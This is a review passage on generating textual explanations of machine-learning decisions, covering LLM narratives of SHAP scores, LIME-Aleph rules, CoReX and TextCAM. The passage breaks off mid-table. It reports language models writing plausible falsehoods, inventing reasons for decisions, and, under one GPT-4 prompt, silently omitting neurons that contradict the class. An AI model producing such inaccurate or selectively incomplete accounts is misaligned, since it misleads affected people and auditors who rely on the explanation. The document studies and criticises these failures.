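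In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion at work, remedial classes for school students and admission to law school. Each prompt contained the person's data, typical values for people who received a favourable decision, and the three features with the largest SHAP scores.

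Another language model then listed the value, direction and rank that each narrative gave for each feature, and the researchers compared these lists with the originals. They checked 100 of the lists by hand and found no mistakes in 94. The table shows how often each model was right about a feature.

| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
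| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A wrong direction is the most serious of these errors because it leads people to believe that something helped them when it hurt them, or the reverse. Since each narrative covers three features, Claude's 1.4% error rate means that at most about 4% of its narratives contained a wrong direction. For gpt-4o-mini, the figure would be about 64% if the errors were independent. Choosing a stronger model therefore makes a larger difference than any found between formats in the 2023 test.

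In 86% of the cases where the narrative got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, it presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In the Saudi employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

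Some models generated made-up reasons when nothing in the scores supported the decision. For students who had never failed a class, two of the models generated explanations that cited past difficulties in the students' records.

Average accuracy for direction was lowest on the German credit data. Three values that sound bad counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a "critical" credit history. gpt-4o-mini never described these correctly. As in the 2018 credit case, the dataset's labels for these values may be wrong. If a language model reverses the direction to fit a wrong label, it hides the oddity that might have led someone to check the data.

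A template avoids plausible falsehoods because it contains no assumptions about what should count as a good or bad sign. The codes in TEXEN should have a similar effect, since a generator given only "F6" can't infer whether a high value sounds good. But without the feature names, a generator can't explain why a feature might matter, and participants in the 2023 test liked GPT-3.5's texts for those explanations.

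Plausible but false explanations also affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, gpt-4o-mini correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. The gap arose because more of the women had one to five years of experience. Neither Claude nor gpt-4.1 showed significant differences of this kind.

Claude, however, varied in how much it explained. When the prompt disclosed race, its narratives for 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones included a statement that race and gender had played no role. The narratives were limited to 250 words, and those with the statement mentioned less than half as many other features as those without it. Accuracy for the top three features would not reveal this difference.

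### Checking a narrative and rewriting it

A program can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) starts with 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3-0324, each explaining four SHAP scores, and 31 of them contained at least one error. The narratives gave the right value for 99.0% of features and the right direction for 95.8%, but the right rank for only 90.0%. The paper uses the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, so 31% overstates how often this model makes errors.

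In their system, a language model extracts the claims from a narrative and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The program lists the features with errors, and the language model rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. The count began at 30 rather than 31 because extracting claims from the same text twice can produce different results.

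Extraction is hard when the wording is vague. If one feature "slightly" improved a football team's chances and another gave them a "minor" boost, it isn't clear which mattered more. Some narratives that the system marked as faulty were therefore arguably correct. The opposite mistake, passing a faulty narrative, would matter more to a reader, but He and Martens did not look for it because an earlier study of the method had found no such cases.

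They also tried adding a language model that suggested ways to make the text flow better, but this undid most of the benefit. After two rewrites, 28 narratives still had errors, and the ranks were less accurate than at the start. Some suggestions grouped similar features, which changed their order, and others reversed a feature's direction to agree with common sense. For example, one student's scores showed that a lack of family support had counted towards passing, which few readers would expect. Editing for flow tends to remove surprising results like this, which an explanation should include.

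### Whether accurate narratives are useful

An accurate narrative may still not help readers make better decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Language models wrote narratives about SHAP scores and also stood in for the human readers. In one experiment, these simulated readers estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the scores and the forecasting model's general error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative, but the difference was not significant.

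This task put any explanation at a disadvantage, because attribution scores show what influenced a forecast, not whether it came true. But Lukassen and colleagues found no gain in accuracy in their four other experiments either. They also report that any text, whatever it contained, made the simulated readers more confident, and that narratives made them worse at noticing when the input was abnormal and the forecast unreliable. These results resemble the gap between confidence and performance in the credit studies, but they are weak evidence about people because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the narratives and judged them.

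### Image maps as lists of numbers

The same approach is harder to apply to images, which lack a table's named columns. Lor and Lim tried it with chest X-rays in *Integrating Visual XAI and LLMs for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis* (2025). They trained a classifier to detect 14 diseases and produced maps with SHAP, LIME and a gradient method. They then gave four language models the diagnosis with the X-ray and a map, both converted to arrays of numbers. They shrank the images to 64 × 64 or 28 × 28 pixels to fit the models' input limits, and they acknowledge that this may remove small but clinically important details.

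The language models wrote textbook descriptions of the diseases when they had no map, and referred to particular regions of the lungs when they had one. Lor and Lim concluded that the maps had grounded the text in the image, but they measured only how readable and how long the texts were, and how often the texts mentioned a disease. They counted length as an advantage, although average length ranged from about 960 to 2,420 words across the combinations of model and map. They did not show the texts to patients or doctors, or check whether the regions named in the text were the ones marked on the map.

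## From LIME's image regions to rules about colour and position

The patches that LIME scores in a photograph have no names, unlike the columns of a credit application. Rabold and colleagues introduced LIME-Aleph in their 2019 paper on relational concepts. It names each patch after its colour and records where it lies relative to the others. The program rearranges the patches, runs the classifier on the new pictures and learns a logical rule from the results. A template can turn the rule into a sentence. The method suits cases like the green and blue blocks, where a saliency map marks both blocks whether or not their arrangement mattered.

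### Learning rules from examples

Aleph is a program for inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss*, explain it with family relations. The program receives facts about who is male and who is whose parent, some pairs of people who are grandfather and grandchild, and some pairs who are not. From these it can learn the rule

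$$\text{grandfather}(A,B)\leftarrow \text{male}(A),\ \text{parent}(A,C),\ \text{parent}(C,B)$$

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". A is B's grandfather if A is male and is a parent of someone who is a parent of B. The letters can stand for anyone, so the rule also works for families outside the examples. A list of scores could show that "male" and "parent" were important, but not that two parent links have to form a chain.

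More formally, the learner has background facts $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$, and looks for a set of rules $H$ such that

$$B\cup H\models e \ \text{ for every } e\in E^+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad B\cup H\not\models e \ \text{ for every } e\in E^-$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies". Aleph starts from one positive example and lists everything the facts imply about it, which gives a very long rule. It then searches for a shorter rule that uses only some of those conditions. According to Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, a doctoral dissertation, Aleph's default score for a candidate rule is the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. If the best rule leaves some positive examples uncovered, Aleph looks for another rule to cover them.

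### How LIME-Aleph makes its examples

A single picture gives Aleph one positive example and nothing to compare it with. LIME-Aleph produces the other examples in five steps:

1. LIME scores the superpixels, and the program keeps the $k$ most important. Because the test pictures show blocks on a grid, the superpixels are the squares of that grid.
2. The program averages the colour of each patch and looks up the nearest named colour, such as "green". It also records the spatial relations between patches: left of, right of, top of, bottom of, on and under. "On" means directly on top, while "top of" can leave a gap.
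3. For every relation, the program swaps the two patches in the picture and reverses the relation in the description.
4. The classifier scores the altered picture. If the score reaches a threshold, the description becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. The original picture is a positive example.
5. Aleph searches for a rule that covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

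In the 2019 paper, the program first keeps the patches with the highest weights. In the dissertation, it also keeps patches with strongly negative scores, because moving one of them can change the decision.

The swaps add information that LIME does not collect, because LIME greys patches out to test whether the classification depends on them but never moves them. The swaps also tie the text more closely to the classifier than verbalisation does, since LIME-Aleph runs the classifier again for every altered picture, while verbalisation only puts scores into words without running it.

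### A green square to the left of a blue one

For their first experiment, Rabold and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial pictures to detect a green square to the left of a blue square. It was right on 93.47% of the validation pictures. They set $k$ to 3, which left room for the two squares and one patch of background, and the threshold to 0.8. The program produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph learned this rule, shown here in simplified notation:

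$$\text{concept}(P)\leftarrow \text{green}(X),\ \text{blue}(Y),\ \text{left\_of}(X,Y)$$

$X$ and $Y$ are patches of the picture $P$. In words, the rule is "The picture belongs to the class because it contains a green square to the left of a blue square." A second picture gave the same rule with the colours listed in the opposite order.

We can see how the swaps lead to this rule by supposing that the three patches lie in a row and that the classifier makes no mistakes:

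| Swap | Order from left to right | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | background, green, blue | yes |
| Background and green | green, background, blue | yes |
| Background and blue | blue, green, background | no |
| Green and blue | background, blue, green | no |

"Green is left of blue" covers the two accepted pictures and neither of the rejected ones. "Background is left of blue" also covers both accepted pictures, but it fails because it covers the rejected picture in the last row too.

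Rabold notes that Aleph left the irrelevant background patch out of the rule. The patch was still useful because it excluded a vaguer rule, "green is left of something". With only the two coloured squares, there would be a single swap, and the vaguer rule would separate the two pictures. In the third row, green is still left of something, but the classifier outputs "no".

The number of examples probably also follows from the table. Three patches form three pairs, and each pair has two relations, since "green is left of blue" comes with "blue is right of green". One altered picture for each relation makes six examples, and the original makes seven. Both relations in a pair lead to the same swap, so the seven examples would come from only four different pictures. If each altered picture counts twice, the table gives three positive and four negative examples, as in the experiment.

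Rabold calls the learned rule perfect because it matches the definition of the concept. But the classifier was wrong on about one validation picture in fifteen, and the rule would not predict its output for those pictures. LIME-Aleph explains only one decision, so its rule doesn't have to hold for every picture. However, readers can't tell from the sentence how different a picture can be before the rule stops applying.

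### The tower

The second experiment used a more complicated class. A tower has a blue block at the bottom and two blocks stacked directly on it, one green and one cyan, in either order. For the same picture of a tower, LIME-Aleph produced different rules depending on $k$:

| Patches kept | Learned rule in words |
|---|---|
| $k=3$ | A cyan block is directly on another block. |
| $k=4$ | A cyan block is somewhere above a blue block. |

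Rabold describes both rules as too general and suggests reading them together. The $k=3$ rule shows that the cyan block can't be at the bottom, and the $k=4$ rule adds the colour of the bottom block. But a cyan block on a blue one, with no green block anywhere, satisfies both rules without being a tower.

Neither rule mentions green, and swapping patches cannot force a rule to include it. Every altered picture rearranges the original's patches, so Aleph never receives a picture without a green block. A rule includes a colour only if it helps to identify which patch has to be where. LIME greys out patches to test whether the classifier needs them, but LIME-Aleph uses the results only to choose the patches and does not pass them to Aleph.

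Swapping the blue and green blocks should also have ruled out the $k=3$ rule, because it leaves the cyan block on top of another block but destroys the tower. Perhaps LIME had not selected all three blocks, or the classifier wrongly accepted the altered picture, or Aleph accepted the rule despite the counterexample. The difference matters to someone checking the classifier. If the classifier accepts any cyan block that sits on another block, the sentence has revealed a real fault, but if LIME left out a block, the fault may lie only in the explanation.

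An earlier test shows that Aleph can miss a condition even without LIME or a trained classifier. Rabold describes invented pictures of ancient graves, which counted as Iron Age if they had at least two of three properties: a narrow shape, thick stones and a northern orientation. Aleph received exact descriptions of ten Iron Age graves and ten Viking graves. For one grave that had all three properties, it returned only "the grave faces north".

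Rabold concludes that choosing good settings is still an open problem. In these experiments, the researchers had defined both classes themselves, so they could see that $k=3$ worked for the squares and failed for the tower. Someone explaining an unfamiliar classifier would have two different sentences for the same decision and no definition to check them against.

### Obstacles to using the method on photographs

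The vocabulary limits what the sentences can express. Suppose the three patches in the earlier table lie in the left, middle and right thirds of the picture, and the classifier accepts any picture whose green square is not in the right third. It would accept the first three pictures and reject the fourth. "Green is left of another patch" fits all four decisions, so Aleph could return that rule even though the classifier ignores the other patches. Aleph cannot express the true rule because its vocabulary describes where patches are relative to each other, not where they are in the frame.

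Average colour is also a crude description. A patch with equal black and white stripes comes out as grey, and a bird's beak would get a colour but no shape. Users can add other attributes and relations if a program can extract them and, for relations, reverse them in the picture. An expert would have to think of a property before the explanation could mention it.

LIME's choice of patches can fail too, especially when the classifier answers "no". If the blue square is on the left and the green one is on the right, greying out any patch leaves a correct classifier's answer at "no". All the LIME scores should then be close to zero, and the choice of the top $k$ would be more or less arbitrary, even though swapping the two squares would change the answer. LIME-Aleph could miss the decisive relation because it selects patches by a test that ignores relations.

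Swapping is easy on a grid because the patches are squares of the same size. Rabold warns that swapping parts of other images can leave holes, so the method doesn't work everywhere. Even a swap without holes can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, such as a face with an eye where the mouth should be. If the classifier rejects that face, it may be reacting to the visible edges of the moved patch rather than the eye's position. LIME's greyed-out patches raise the same concern, but here the altered pictures also determine which examples Aleph counts as positive and negative.

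### Using the network's own features

The same group later replaced LIME's patches with features from inside the network. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) aimed to explain a whole classifier instead of one decision. Their networks distinguished normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth shuffled. Additional models used the networks' internal features to locate these parts, and Aleph learned rules from 50 positive and 50 negative pictures close to the classifier's threshold. For one network, the rule amounts to "A face has a nose above a mouth and another part above the nose."

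This approach needs no swapped pictures, and the rules agreed with the three networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of the test pictures. But this doesn't establish that the networks followed the same reasoning as the rules. Any correct definition of a normal face would agree with an accurate classifier on almost every picture, even if the classifier had learned to spot traces of the editing. The rules could mention only eyes, noses and mouths because the researchers had supplied only those concepts.

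In a 2022 study, Rabold let the user supply the vocabulary. The dissertation describes a test on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. The user labelled important patches as eye, ear or whiskers in 4 of 20 cat pictures, and a program searched the other pictures for similar features. Learning from the labels improved the average best match only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes and from 0.33 to 0.34 for ears, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

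*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ordinary photographs. Its system, CoReX, uses the method of Achtibat and colleagues to split a saliency map by internal feature. People can name each feature by looking at the pictures in which it contributed most to the classifier's decision. Aleph then learns rules about how the features are arranged. One rule distinguishes teapots from vases by a spout to the right of a handle, so it covers teapots that face right. For a classifier that sorted faces by gender, the rules for "female" included hair, eyes and a smiling mouth.

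Finzel and colleagues also gave CoReX a more demanding test of faithfulness. They switched off the features named in the rules and checked whether the classifier's F1 score fell, F1 being a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. In both conditions they also switched off the features that had counted too little for Aleph to use.

| Pictures | F1 without the minor features | F1 also without the rule features |
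|---|---|---|
| Normal and shuffled faces (test) | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Faces sorted by gender, rules for "female" (test) | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, rules for "teapot" (training) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue (test) | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The results for the shuffled faces are good evidence that the network relied on the features in the rules. The teapot classifier did just as well without its rule features, so the sentence about the spout and the handle describes features it didn't need. Switching off more of a network should also be expected to reduce performance somewhat, and the table doesn't include a comparison with an equal number of other important features. This test also doesn't show whether the arrangement of the features mattered, which LIME-Aleph's swaps were meant to test.

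### Tests with people

When Rabold and colleagues published LIME-Aleph, they planned to test its explanations on people but had not yet done so. The group's two later studies measured what people preferred or found helpful, but neither used LIME-Aleph's output.

The paper with the grandfather rule includes an online survey of 73 people. They rated four kinds of explanation for two concepts, a grandfather and an arch made of toy blocks. One kind was a near miss, which is a counterexample that differs from a true example in only a small way. A grandmother is a near miss for "grandfather", and two pillars that touch under a roof are a near miss for "arch". The table gives average helpfulness from 1 to 5 for the three main kinds:

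| What the explanation should help with | Rule | Example | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 |
| Grandfather: what does not belong | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 |
| Arch: the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 |
| Arch: what does not belong | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 |

For the arch, which participants could see in a drawing, they found the rule slightly less helpful than an example. When they chose between pairs of explanations, they most often preferred an example paired with a near miss. LIME-Aleph already produces similar pairs, since each swapped picture that the classifier rejects differs from the original by one exchange. Showing such a pair next to the sentence might help readers see where the class ends. The survey supports this only indirectly, because participants judged explanations of familiar concepts, not of a classifier.

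Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX with four bird experts, who ranked explanations by how useful they were for distinguishing groups of similar species. The experts saw heat maps, template-based sentences, the two combined, and official species descriptions. They ranked the combination above heat maps or sentences alone. Agreement among the four was moderate for sparrows but low for blackbirds (0.70 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the preference is uncertain for blackbirds.

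The experts also ranked the official descriptions, which contain no information about the network, above the heat maps and the sentences. An expert can find a description useful for telling birds apart without learning how the network does it, so these rankings can't show that the combined explanations helped anyone understand the network. The researchers could have tested this by asking the experts to predict the network's answers for new photographs, particularly ones it gets wrong.

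## Naming the visual features behind a highlighted region

CoReX relies on people to name a network's internal features. Other systems automate the naming. Some name the objects inside a highlighted region, while others attempt the harder task of naming the features the classifier responded to there, such as a colour, texture or shape. An object's name can be correct and still be the wrong reason for the classification. If a map highlights a red ball, "ball" correctly names the object, but a classifier that sorts objects by colour would have given the same answer for a red cube.

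### Naming the objects in the region

*Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses a template to turn heat maps into captions. The program draws a box around each connected hot area, crops the photograph to that box, and passes the crop to CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns images into vectors (lists of numbers) and the other does the same for text, so a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. The program compares the crop with a list of names of everyday objects and picks the closest one. It adds the box's size and position, the hottest parts of the box, and the three most common colours among the highlighted pixels.

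The classifier contributes only the map. The name comes from CLIP and the colours come from the pixels, so "pale orange" in a caption about a dog doesn't mean that the classifier used the colour. Tursun and colleagues sent ChatGPT a caption about two birds and asked whether the network was useful for locating birds. ChatGPT took the listed colours as a sign that the network could distinguish colour patterns associated with birds, although the caption contained no evidence for that.

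The object names can also be wrong. One map covered a go-kart and its driver, but the caption mentioned only a "car" because the list of objects doesn't include go-karts. In another photograph, the caption called two identical objects a "kite" and a "bird". Tursun and colleagues corrected both captions by hand before sending them to ChatGPT, and they judged the resulting reports using only examples.

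*TbExplain* (Aminimehr, Khani and colleagues, 2024) explains classifiers that recognise scenes such as bedrooms. An object detector draws a box around each object, and a LIME or Grad-CAM map shows which parts of the picture influenced the classification. TbExplain multiplies the share of each box that the map covers by the detector's confidence. If the product exceeds a threshold, a template sentence names the object as a reason for the decision. The best threshold in the paper's tests was 0.08, so for an object detected with 90% confidence, the map needs to cover only about 9% of the box. The text could therefore name a bed when the map marked only a strip of wallpaper inside the bed's box.

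To check TbExplain's sentences, three of the researchers chose up to three typical objects for each of 108 scenes and compared them with the objects TbExplain had named. The objects matched 65.94% of the time, which Aminimehr and colleagues interpret as how often the text correctly describes the classifier's reasoning. But a bed is typical of a bedroom whether or not the classifier used it, so the figure measures how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the classifier's reasoning.

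When the classifier's confidence is below 70%, TbExplain also replaces the classifier's prediction with a scene chosen based on the objects it has detected, and names those objects in the sentence. This raised accuracy from 78.34% to 82.47% on one set of indoor scenes. In these cases the named objects did determine the answer, but the sentence no longer describes the classifier.

### How TextCAM turns a map into words

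Zhao and colleagues designed TextCAM to name the visual features behind a highlighted region. It starts from a class activation map, which is a weighted sum of a network's channels, and replaces each channel's grid of activations with a direction in CLIP's embedding space.

To find out what channel $j$ responds to, TextCAM runs a set of reference pictures through the classifier. It selects the 100 pictures that activate the channel most and the 100 that activate it least, and CLIP turns all 200 into vectors. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the direction $p_j$ along which the two groups' averages are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. If the first group contains red things and the second doesn't, $p_j$ should point roughly towards CLIP's vector for "red".

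TextCAM then combines these directions using the same weights that made the map:

$$V_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^c\,A_j(x) \qquad\qquad T_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^c\,a_j(x)\,p_j$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $c$ is the class and $d$ is the number of channels. $A_j(x)$ is the grid that shows where channel $j$ responds, and $a_j(x)$ is the average of that grid. The weight $w_j^c$ measures how much channel $j$ counts towards the class, and comes from the method that made the map, such as Grad-CAM. The first sum gives the saliency map $V_c(x)$. The second gives $T_c(x)$, a vector in CLIP's space that should describe what the weighted channels respond to.

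Suppose a network has one channel for red things and one for round things. Both respond equally across a red ball and nowhere else, so we can leave out their average activations. Suppose also that the CLIP vectors for "red" and "ball" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that the two channels point in exactly those directions.

| Classifier | Weight of "red" channel | Weight of "round" channel | Map value on the ball | $T_c$ |
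|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Shape | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | (0.1, 0.9) |

The maps are identical because both channels respond in the same place, but the vectors differ because the channels point in different directions.

For each picture, TextCAM uses only the classifier's activations and weights, plus directions it has already learned from the reference set. Its words are therefore tied more closely to the classifier than a caption is, because captioning starts from what CLIP recognises in the picture.

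The last step is to find a few words that fit $T_c$. TextCAM chooses a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of $N$ words and phrases by solving

$$\omega^*=\arg\min_{\omega\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert T_c-E\omega\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\omega\rVert_1+\beta\,\omega^{\top}G_{\text{off}}\,\omega$$

Each column of the matrix $E$ is the CLIP vector of one vocabulary entry, and $\omega$ is the list of weights, so $E\omega$ is a weighted sum of these vectors. The first term measures how far this sum is from $T_c$. The second is $\alpha$ times the sum of the weights and pushes most of them to zero, as Lasso does in LIME. The matrix $G_{\text{off}}$ holds the similarity of each pair of different entries, with zeros on its diagonal, so the third term discourages using near-synonyms such as "red" and "crimson" together. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

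For the toy colour classifier, $\alpha=0.2$ gives "red" a weight of 0.7 and "ball" a weight of 0, so only "red" remains. TextCAM shows up to five words by default.

TextCAM can also draw a separate map for each word. It assigns every channel to one of the selected words, moving channels between words as long as this improves the fit. For a photograph of an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" marked different regions. Because every channel is assigned to a word, a channel that fits none of them still adds colour to one of the maps.

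### Different words for the same ball

The main test of TextCAM uses the shape and colour classifiers from the first section, which classify simple rendered objects in the style of the CLEVR dataset. For the red ball, TextCAM gave "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier, even though the two classifiers' maps were nearly identical. For a blue cube, it gave "cube" and "blue".

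Zhao and colleagues later repeated the test with 100 new pictures for each classifier, including scenes with yellow cylinders as a distraction. TextCAM's top word was correct for all of them. This is much stronger evidence than two pictures, but the test was easy. TextCAM had only six words to choose from (red, blue, yellow, cube, ball and cylinder), and it took the word whose vector was closest in direction to $T_c$, without the sparse selection step.

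The correct word was always the classifier's own answer, so a program that printed the predicted label would also have scored 100%. The test shows that TextCAM can distinguish a colour classifier from a shape classifier, which the maps could not do, but it does not show that TextCAM can uncover an unexpected reason for a prediction. Showing that would require a shape classifier that answers "ball" because the object is red, and TextCAM would have to output "red".

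Zhao and colleagues came close to this in another experiment. They trained a classifier to recognise three shapes, using pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. They then switched off 175 of the network's 2,048 channels, chosen because they carried information about colour. Accuracy rose from 75.67% to 84.33% on test pictures where colour was unrelated to shape. They report that TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes while the maps stayed much the same. A faithful method should produce this result, but they don't give the word counts.

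The rise in accuracy is not evidence for TextCAM, because Zhao and colleagues found the colour channels with a separate linear classifier and could have made the same improvement without generating any text. They also didn't compare switching off these channels with switching off 175 other channels.

Another test of TextCAM used networks trained on four kinds of picture and classified the method's top word for each of 1,000 test images as a colour, shape or texture. Shape words dominated for sketches and quick drawings, and colour words were more common for clip art. This is reassuring, but a program that described the pictures without using the networks would probably produce the same pattern, since sketches have little colour to describe.

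The TextCAM abstract claims that the method improves human understanding, but none of the paper's experiments involved human participants. A simple test would be to show people the saliency map for an image of a red ball, with or without TextCAM's word, and ask them to predict how the same classifier would label a red cube.

### From active neurons to a written explanation

TextCAM adds up all the channels before generating words. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) instead names the most influential channels, which it calls neurons, one at a time. Its pipeline builds a structured record of the active neurons, and a language model turns that record into prose.

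The pipeline first selects ten neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in one layer, and $R_i$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in the layer before it. The contribution $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ multiplied by the weight of its connection to $j$, and the sum in the denominator covers all the neurons that feed into $j$. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2.

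Next, a program called MILAN finds the training pictures that activate each selected neuron most strongly and writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. The pipeline also divides the neuron's activation map into a three-by-three grid and records where the activation is more than half its maximum. GPT-4 then writes the explanation from the predicted class, the ten phrases and their positions.

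For a photograph that the classifier labelled "lakeside", the text mentioned water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom, and "items with straight features". The last phrase is vague and unlikely to appear in an ordinary caption, but it reflects how a neuron can respond to a pattern that isn't an object. The photograph may not contain volcanoes, because MILAN's phrase describes what usually activates the neuron.

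The record links each phrase to a neuron and a place, which makes it easy to check. GPT-4's text is less reliable because GPT-4 is prompted to leave out neurons that do not fit the class and never mention the omission. The prompt's example is a neuron for animal heads in a picture labelled "dentist". If the classifier had relied on that neuron, this would be the most important thing to report, since it would suggest that the classifier had learned something wrong. Leaving it out makes the explanation more plausible but hides evidence of the fault.

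### Testing the pipeline by covering regions and switching off neurons

Wojciechowski and colleagues explained the predictions of a small ImageNet classifier and compared their texts with those of two other systems. One was Show, Attend and Tell, an image captioner. The other was NLX-GPT, which learns to write explanations from annotated examples. The table shows how often the classifier's answer changed in three tests.

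| Change to the picture or network | Show, Attend and Tell | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the regions that the text gives as reasons (higher is better) | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Keep only the regions in the text (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Switch off neurons chosen from the text (higher is better) | 20% | 19% | 66% |

For the first two tests, people read each explanation and placed white rectangles on the picture. The pipeline did best in both, although keeping only the regions it mentioned still changed the answer two-thirds of the time. Its explanations are much longer than the others and often mention several places, which may have led people to cover more of the picture. The instructions allowed them to cover up to half of it.

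Even without this problem, covering a region can't show which feature in it influenced the prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* that "snake body" and "scaly texture" lead to covering almost the same pixels. The test would confirm both phrases or neither. At best, it confirms the location, which a saliency map already gives.

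The third test examines the features more directly. People read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's phrases. The researchers then switched those neurons off. With the pipeline's texts, the average probability of the original class fell by 0.34, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the other systems. This is good evidence that the text led readers to neurons that mattered to the classification. However, GPT-4 had written the pipeline's texts from the same phrases that appeared in the list, so readers could succeed by matching words. The other systems' texts were not written from those phrases.

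The researchers also checked how accurately GPT-4's texts reported the records. Readers found information that wasn't in the record in 8% of the texts and important omissions in 44%, and judged only 58% acceptable overall. When Llama 3 70B wrote the texts instead, the share with invented information rose to 46%, but readers still judged 58% acceptable, so overall acceptability was a poor indicator of invented content.

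In a separate study, five researchers in explainable AI and five non-experts rated explanations from 1 to 5. They found the pipeline's texts more convincing than those of NLX-GPT or the captioner (3.07 against 2.25 and 2.08). They also felt they understood the classifier's decision better, but nobody tested whether they could predict its answers.

### Missing words and misleading associations

A method that picks words from a list can't name a feature that isn't on the list. If TextCAM's vocabulary for the rendered objects had lacked "red", it would have explained the colour classifier's decision with the next closest word, perhaps "ball", without warning the reader. For ordinary photographs, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT write a broad list of colours, textures, shapes, objects and abstract concepts, but a classifier can also use patterns that have no common name.

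A program could warn readers when no word fits well. In TextCAM, the distance between $T_c$ and the chosen mixture of words measures the misfit, much as LIME's loss does. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) suggests a similar check for its method, TEXTER. Uniformly low similarity scores or an unstable ranking would indicate that the list needs more words.

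A larger vocabulary doesn't solve the second problem, which is that CLIP has associations of its own. Because it learned from paired pictures and captions, it can match a picture with things that aren't visible in it. For a photograph of an American bullfrog, an earlier method called Text-To-Concept selected the phrase "distinctive ribbit sound", although a classifier that receives only pixels can't have used a sound.

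TextCAM doesn't match words to the picture being explained, but CLIP's associations can still affect the explanation through the reference pictures. Suppose a channel responds to curved beaks, and most of the pictures that activate it show parrots in trees. The direction that separates these from the other pictures may point towards "leafy" as much as towards "curved", because CLIP processes each reference picture as a whole, including the parts where the channel didn't respond.

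TEXTER is designed to remove irrelevant content before CLIP selects the words. It finds the six internal features that contribute most to a decision, generates an artificial image that activates them strongly, and matches phrases to this image rather than to the photograph. For a photograph of a cat surrounded by cushions, Text-To-Concept gave "cushions", while TEXTER gave "whisker spots".

The usual automatic scores can't show which of these answers is more faithful, because each method scored best on the kind of image it had used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well each method's phrases matched the photographs, and Text-To-Concept scored best for all five classifiers tested. TEXTER scored best for all five when they compared the phrases with its artificial images instead.

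Their 2026 paper therefore tests each phrase on the classifier itself, with this influence score:

$$I_c(x;\hat v_t)=g_c(z+\epsilon\,\hat v_t)-g_c(z)$$

Here $z$ is the classifier's internal feature vector for picture $x$, and $g_c(z)$ is the resulting score for class $c$. Moving $z$ a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction $\hat v_t$ makes the features more similar to phrase $t$ once they are translated into CLIP's space. A positive result means more of what the phrase describes would raise the class score. If adding "orange plumage" lowers the score for a bird species, orange plumage is unlikely to be a reason for the decision.

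Yamauchi and colleagues used this score to choose phrases in a new method, FaithTrace, and compared it with the earlier methods on 1,000 photographs. The table shows how often the top phrase lowered the predicted class's score, as a range across five classifiers.

| How the method chose the phrase | Phrase lowered the class score |
|---|---|
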